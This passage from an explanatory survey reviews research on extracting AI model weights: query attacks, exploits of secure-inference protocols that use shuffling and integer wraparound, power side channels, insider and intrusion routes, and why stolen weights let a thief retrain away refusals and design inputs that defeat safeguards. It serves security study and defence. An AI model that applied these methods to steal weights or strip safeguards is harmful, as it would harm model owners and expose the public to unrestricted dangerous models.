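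The bank could make this much harder by rounding the score to two decimals, unless the attacker can change the inputs finely enough to find where the rounded score jumps.

A network this small is also cheap to train, so there is little reason to steal it just to have a copy. The weights would be more useful to someone who wants to manipulate the original network's decisions. For example, a borrower who had a lender's weights could calculate the smallest change to a loan application that turns a refusal into an approval.

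### Encrypted and split inference

An attacker who can see the values that pass between a network's layers doesn't need to recover the layers one at a time. Some secure-inference protocols expose these values to save time. Secure-inference protocols keep the input and the weights private by computing on encrypted numbers or on numbers split into random shares. Multiplying by a weight matrix is fairly fast in this form, but functions such as GELU and softmax account for 75% to 90% of the running time. Some protocols therefore let the customer's computer evaluate these functions on unencrypted values, which makes the whole computation tens of times faster.

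Without further protection, the customer would see what goes into each weight matrix and what comes out, and could find the matrix by solving linear equations. These protocols therefore shuffle the entries of every vector into a new random order for each query. Even 100 entries have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, far too many for the customer to guess the right one.

Li and colleagues found that the customer can align the shuffled vectors without guessing. Shuffling moves numbers around but doesn't change them, so if two vectors were nearly identical before shuffling, the customer can match each number in one with the closest number in the other. Once all the vectors are in the same order, the customer can use the linear equations again. The recovered matrices have scrambled rows and columns, but this doesn't affect the copy's output.

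Li and colleagues targeted Pythia-70M and GPT-2, two small trained language models with 6 and 12 blocks respectively. They recovered every type of weight matrix in every block, and most of the weights differed from the true ones by 0.0001 to 0.01. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Model | Original | Recovered copy | Copy after fine-tuning |
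|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 31.8 | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 | 21.1 | 47.9 | 21.2 |

The unaltered copies were clearly worse than the originals, but at most six minutes of further training made them almost as good. This makes them useful to a thief, even if the training brought their weights no closer to the true ones.

The attack works despite trained weights, many blocks and text-only input, each of which stops attackers who see only a model's final output. Extra depth requires no extra queries, because each query reveals vectors from every layer. Li and colleagues used 16 queries for each unit in the model's widest layer, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 49,000 for GPT-2. At the same ratio, a model with the feed-forward width of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 850,000 queries, less than 1% of the number estimated for extracting just one block of that width from its outputs.

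This extrapolation is optimistic, because Li and colleagues expect the recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Their cost estimate of about $1 is also too low for a real attack. It is based on the price of ordinary text generation, but secure inference takes far more computation and communication.

A company can prevent the attack by encrypting the whole computation, so that the customer sees only the final result, but this gives up the gain in speed. The attack doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, which runs entirely on the company's servers and never sends intermediate values to the customer.

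A company could create a similar weakness by running part of a model on the customer's device and the rest on its own servers. The device would send and receive the vectors that pass between the two parts. If the servers ran only one block, a customer who tampered with the device would have almost exactly the access that Zheng and colleagues assume.

According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the arithmetic of secure inference can also help an attacker. Many protocols represent values as whole numbers within a fixed range, and a value that goes past one end of the range wraps around to the other. For example, if the range runs from −128 to 127, adding 1 to 127 gives −128.

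This makes the output jump, even if the network's activations are smooth. The attacker can search for the jumps much as they would for a ReLU's kinks. Zhang and colleagues recovered all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activations and widening layers. They needed much less precision than Asselineau and colleagues did. They also improved the neuron wiggle, and on their test networks the new version found every sign correctly with 30% to 74% fewer queries.

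A protocol could presumably avoid the jumps by using a range that no permitted input can exceed. Until protocols do this, a network that is otherwise hard to extract may become easier to extract when a company encrypts it to protect privacy.

### Models on users' devices

Companies increasingly run models on cameras, drones and cars instead of their own servers. The owner of such a device may be able to send the model as many inputs as they like without the company noticing. They can also measure the chip's power use, which depends on the numbers it is processing.

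*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* tests how much an attacker can learn from power use under ideal conditions. The researchers simulated noise-free measurements and assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. They counted how many measurements the attacker needed to build a copy about as accurate as the original. For comparison, they attacked AES, a standard cipher.

| Target | Layers | Measurements needed |
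|---|---|---|
| AES (complete key) | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of measurements needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights had little effect. Recovering every weight exactly was harder still, and 150,000 measurements weren't enough even for a small classifier. A little noise could multiply the number of measurements needed by 100. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

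Trained weights were easier to recover than random ones. Foerster and colleagues found the reverse for query attacks on ReLU networks. In the randomly initialized networks, the values in later layers overflowed or shrank towards zero, so every weight recovered from the fourth or fifth layer onwards was wrong. Tests on random weights can therefore make an attack look better or worse than it is.

Physical measurements may be more useful when combined with queries. The same paper describes an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses a chip's electromagnetic emissions to tell whether individual ReLUs are on. In a deep network, this could directly reveal a neuron's sign and layer, which are hard to find through queries alone.

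The owner of a device might not need either method, because the device has to hold the weights in its memory. RAND lists several ways to read protected chips and memory, and considers them within the reach of skilled state attackers. Models with trillions of parameters don't fit on a camera or a drone, so these attacks threaten smaller models.

RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak all the weights of a model in a data centre through physical emissions, because there are too many weights and the emissions carry too little information. An attacker might instead use the emissions to find something much smaller, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

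### Intrusion and insiders

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights or get closer to them. Two of these are extraction through queries and distillation. Most of the others are familiar to security teams, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribing employees or compromising a supplier. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world. By 2024, people who already had copies had leaked at least one leading model, and arguably two.

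RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies. Their opinions of query extraction ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible", but most agreed that attacks specific to AI were highly uncertain. They also broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

The experiments since then have made it harder to argue that extracting a frontier model is either very easy or infeasible. The best attack on a complete block has reached only a million random weights, but the known proofs of hardness apply to specially constructed networks, not trained ones.

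Given the size of a large model, a thief would prefer to copy its weights directly. A trillion 8-bit weights take up one terabyte, which an intruder could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Recovering them from the model's text output would take hundreds of billions of tokens, even at the theoretical minimum.

However, a company can watch for the bulk transfer needed to copy a frontier model's weights from its servers, while the answers to a thief's queries would leave through the same channel as everyone else's. The thief would still have to hide an enormous number of queries among those of ordinary customers, and RAND notes that avoiding detection would be a particular difficulty.

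An attacker could also combine query attacks with other methods. Query attacks usually require knowing the architecture, which RAND considers much harder to protect than the weights. Many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it.

In July 2026, RAND researchers applied the same approach to technical know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways this know-how could leak and notes that a brief conversation is sometimes enough. An insider with no access to the weights could therefore remove one of a query attacker's obstacles.

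Better security against other kinds of theft could eventually make query extraction more attractive to attackers. RAND defined five levels of security, the highest of which should protect a model from the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres. Today, a state that can bribe an employee or break into a supplier has little reason to attempt query extraction. If companies closed off those routes, the state would have more reason to invest in query extraction, because a company can't sell access to a model without answering queries.

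### What weights offer that an imitation doesn't

Distillation avoids nearly all the obstacles to extracting weights through queries. The attacker needs only the target's text outputs, and it doesn't matter how many layers the target has, how it rounds numbers or whether it uses a mixture of experts. Distillation produces a different model that behaves similarly on the kinds of questions the attacker asked.

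For someone who wants a cheap chatbot, that may be enough. The actual weights, or a close copy of them, offer several further advantages.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who distils a model also avoids part of the training cost, but still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it.

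A thief who steals a model's weights also gets all of its abilities, including those nobody thought to test. Jagielski and colleagues trained an imitation that matched its target much less often on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Someone imitating a language model likewise has to query the model on every skill they want to copy.

This matters most for abilities that the company tries to block. If a service refuses to answer questions about weapons, a model trained to imitate its answers learns to refuse as well. But someone with the weights can retrain the original model to answer, and the company can't monitor what they do with it. RAND is mainly concerned about this unrestricted use of a dangerous model.

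Finally, the weights let an attacker calculate exactly how each input affects the output, which helps them design inputs that defeat the original model's safeguards. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* showed that an approximate copy is enough for this.

A successful query attack would give a thief all these advantages even if it recovered only the effective parameters, because the thief could use and retrain a functionally equivalent model in the same way as the original.

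### The pace of the research

In 2026, attacks on transformers progressed from a single attention head to several heads in August, then to several small blocks at very high precision in November, and then to a larger block in 16-bit arithmetic in early December.

Some of this progress came from giving the attacker a whole vector per query instead of the single number that Kim and Kim allowed. All these attacks assume that the attacker can send arbitrary vectors as input. Researchers have made the targets much more realistic but have barely begun to study attacks under the restrictions that a language model customer faces.

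AI systems helped Zheng and colleagues develop the latest attack, from the proofs to the code. The attack has four stages, each with its own mathematics and code, and extending it to handle position information or more blocks would take much more of the same work. If AI systems can do a growing share of that work, the next advances may come faster than the previous ones. However, Zheng and colleagues don't estimate how much time the AI systems saved, and one paper can't establish a trend.

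An attack on a few trained blocks in 16-bit arithmetic therefore seems likely within the next few years, perhaps much sooner. Attacking a deployed model would still be much harder, because it would require recovering inner weights from text alone. None of this year's papers offers a method for that.

AI assistance makes it harder to predict when, or whether, that will happen. AI can't recover information that a service never reveals, such as digits lost to rounding. But text carries some information about the weights, and nobody has proved that a trained model's text is too hard to decode. The next useful evidence would come from an experiment on a small trained transformer in which the attacker can send only tokens. Recovering even one inner layer from next-token probabilities would give companies reason to take this method of theft much more seriously.
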